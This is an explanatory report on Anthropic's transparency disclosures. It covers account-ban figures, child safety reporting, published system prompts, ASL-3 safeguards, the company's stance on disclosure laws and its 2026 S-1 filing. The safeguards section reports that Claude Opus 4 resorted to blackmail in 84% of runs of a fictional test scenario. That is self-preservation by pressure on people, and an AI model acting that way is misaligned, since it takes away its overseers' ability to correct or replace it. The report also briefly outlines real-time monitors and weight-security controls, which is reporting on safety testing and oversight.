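The Transparency Hub is a set of pages on Anthropic's website about its models, its voluntary commitments and how it enforces its rules. Every six months, the company reports how many accounts it banned. The table combines Anthropic's updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
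|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic gave no reason on the page. It may have had more users, more misuse or better detection. The share of appeals that succeeded also more than tripled, which suggests the company either made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. The page doesn't break bans down by type of violation or give the total number of accounts, so readers can't tell which explanation is right or how likely a user is to be banned.

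Anthropic also changed how it described the bans, from a response to violations of its usage policy in August 2025 to one that also covered its terms of service and its policy on the regions where it offers Claude by January 2026. Some of the increase in bans between the two halves of 2025 may therefore come from counting more kinds of violation.

The child safety figures are also hard to compare over time. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026, it gave the number of reports instead of pieces of content, which was 15,079. Its detection had also improved. In August 2025 it described only a system that matches uploads against known images, but 2,018 of the 2026 reports came from software that recognizes new ones.

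The hub also has reports on government requests for user data, starting with the first half of 2024. For US national security requests, Anthropic gives only a range, 0 to 99 for all of 2024, and publishes it after a one-year delay. The 2024 index had an indicator for a summary of government inquiries, which is similar to what these reports provide. Anthropic did not get that point, and the 2025 edition no longer has the indicator.

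The law requires Anthropic to publish some of the material on the hub. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers content moderation and complaints for certain features of the Claude website from May to December 2025. For example, Anthropic and its web search provider block URLs that contain illegal material.

Anthropic also publishes reports on misuse of Claude, including one on a cyber espionage campaign in which the attackers relied heavily on AI. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) links a rule change to such a report. Anthropic had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across several sections, so Anthropic combined them into one section that took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic chooses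 which cases to describe, so the reports don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

### Usage data, system prompts and safeguards

The Economic Index is Anthropic's research series on how people use Claude. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to sort conversations by type of task, and publishes the results without identifying users. The September 2025 report, based on data from August, also listed the 30 countries with the largest shares of worldwide use and the 20 with the most use per person. These figures show where Claude is popular, but not how many people use it or how often. Anthropic has described the series as a contribution to the study of AI's economic effects.

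Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. A system prompt is text that the developer places before a conversation to guide the model's behavior. The prompt for Claude Opus 4 is more than a thousand words long. It instructs Claude to refuse to write malicious code even when the user seems to have a good reason, and not to begin an answer by praising the question. It also states that Claude's reliable knowledge ends at the end of January 2025, although the system card lists web data up to March 2025.

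The system prompts Anthropic publishes help outsiders work out whether one of Claude's habits comes from a written instruction or from training. They are of limited use outside Anthropic's own apps, because companies that build products on Claude write their own prompts.

Anthropic published a separate report on Claude Opus 4's safeguards when it released the model in May 2025. The company's safety policy defines AI Safety Levels, which require stronger protections as models become more dangerous. Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. One threshold for this level is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

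The report covers AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous information, and security measures that protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave its systems, which would slow down anyone copying such large files. It also requires two people to approve certain actions and controls which software employees can run on their computers.

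The Claude 4 system card includes some test results for these safeguards. The new protections blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated its biology-related prompts. The company also published results that reflect badly on the model, including that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs in one version of a fictional test scenario.

### Anthropic's position on disclosure rules

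Anthropic supports laws that would make AI companies disclose more about safety. In its early 2025 response to a draft report by the California governor's AI working group, it backed greater transparency about companies' safety and security protocols.

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed rules for the largest AI developers that could apply at state, federal or international level. Each company would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and a system card summarizing its tests and safeguards. Companies could leave out information that would endanger the public or the model's security. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would also help protect whistleblowers.

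Two months later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, although it said it would prefer a federal law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic said the law would formalize practices it and other leading companies already followed. By July 2026, Anthropic listed a Frontier Compliance Framework next to its older safety policy on the Transparency Hub.

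These rules mostly cover subjects on which Anthropic already does well in the index. In 2025, it earned the points for risk thresholds, risk evaluations and whistleblower protection. Neither its own proposal nor SB 53 would require it to publish the sources of its training data, the computing power behind a model or the number of its users. Anthropic's position is consistent with its complaint that some indicators have little to do with safety, but also convenient, since the company has mainly supported requirements it could meet without revealing much more.

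In July 2025, Anthropic said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter must document facts such as a model's size, training computation, energy use and data sources. They give regulators much of this on request but don't have to publish it. Anthropic therefore accepted that regulators could see information it had refused to give the index team.

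Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about subjects such as usage policies. Anthropic fits this pattern, but the companies may have had those policies before they signed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. They have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before August 2025, including Claude 4. In the EU's template, developers name the main public datasets and give the approximate amount of data. Anthropic called both pieces of information proprietary in 2025.

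In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The case shows how large the legal risks around training data can be and why authors would want developers to list their sources.

### The October 2026 filing

The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's website, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Anthropic's disclosures since the 2025 edition therefore have no official score.

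The most important new source is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. Companies must file this document before they sell shares to the public, and it must describe their finances and the risks to investors.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported the details on suppliers, costs and revenue. The information about large customers came out earlier that month in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cited Reuters reporting on the prospectus. The table compares these disclosures with five indicators that Anthropic failed in 2025.

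| Indicator | Disclosed in 2026 | Also needed under the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Computing supplier | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the main suppliers; Anthropic also has deals with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda | The supplier for the model being scored, or a reasonable account of how several suppliers shared the work |
| Hardware | Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips | The type and number of chips used for that model |
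| Cost of the model | $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 | The cost of building that model |
| Consumer and business use | About 80% of revenue came from business customers who pay by usage | A full split between consumers and businesses |
| Largest business customers | Two customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025 | The names of the top five |

The split between consumers and businesses is the closest match, since the indicator accepts revenue as a measure. In the first half of 2026, businesses that pay by usage provided $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue, or about 80%. The total business share may be higher, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions to businesses.

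The cost figures are much further from meeting the index's criteria, because they cover all of Anthropic's research over six months, including models it had not yet released. Research cost about four times the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving Claude to customers. A competitor can learn something about Anthropic's priorities from these figures, but little about how it trained a particular model.

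Reports on the filing also differ on how much computing power Anthropic has agreed to buy. Forlini put its future commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud computing and up to $750 billion with leased chips, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave roughly $800 billion. The differences probably depend on which leases and options each author included. One of the largest agreements gives Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. These agreements mostly cover future capacity, so they don't show where Anthropic trained the models it already sells.

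Anthropic has not named its two largest customers. Each paid about $550 million, based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Some investors have guessed that they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but neither Anthropic nor the two companies had confirmed this when 程 reported it.

The filing also includes an estimate that no indicator covers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. With revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, that would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The Transparency Hub's ban figures don't measure this revenue, because they count a free account and a large business customer equally. Anthropic disclosed the estimate to warn investors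 that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.
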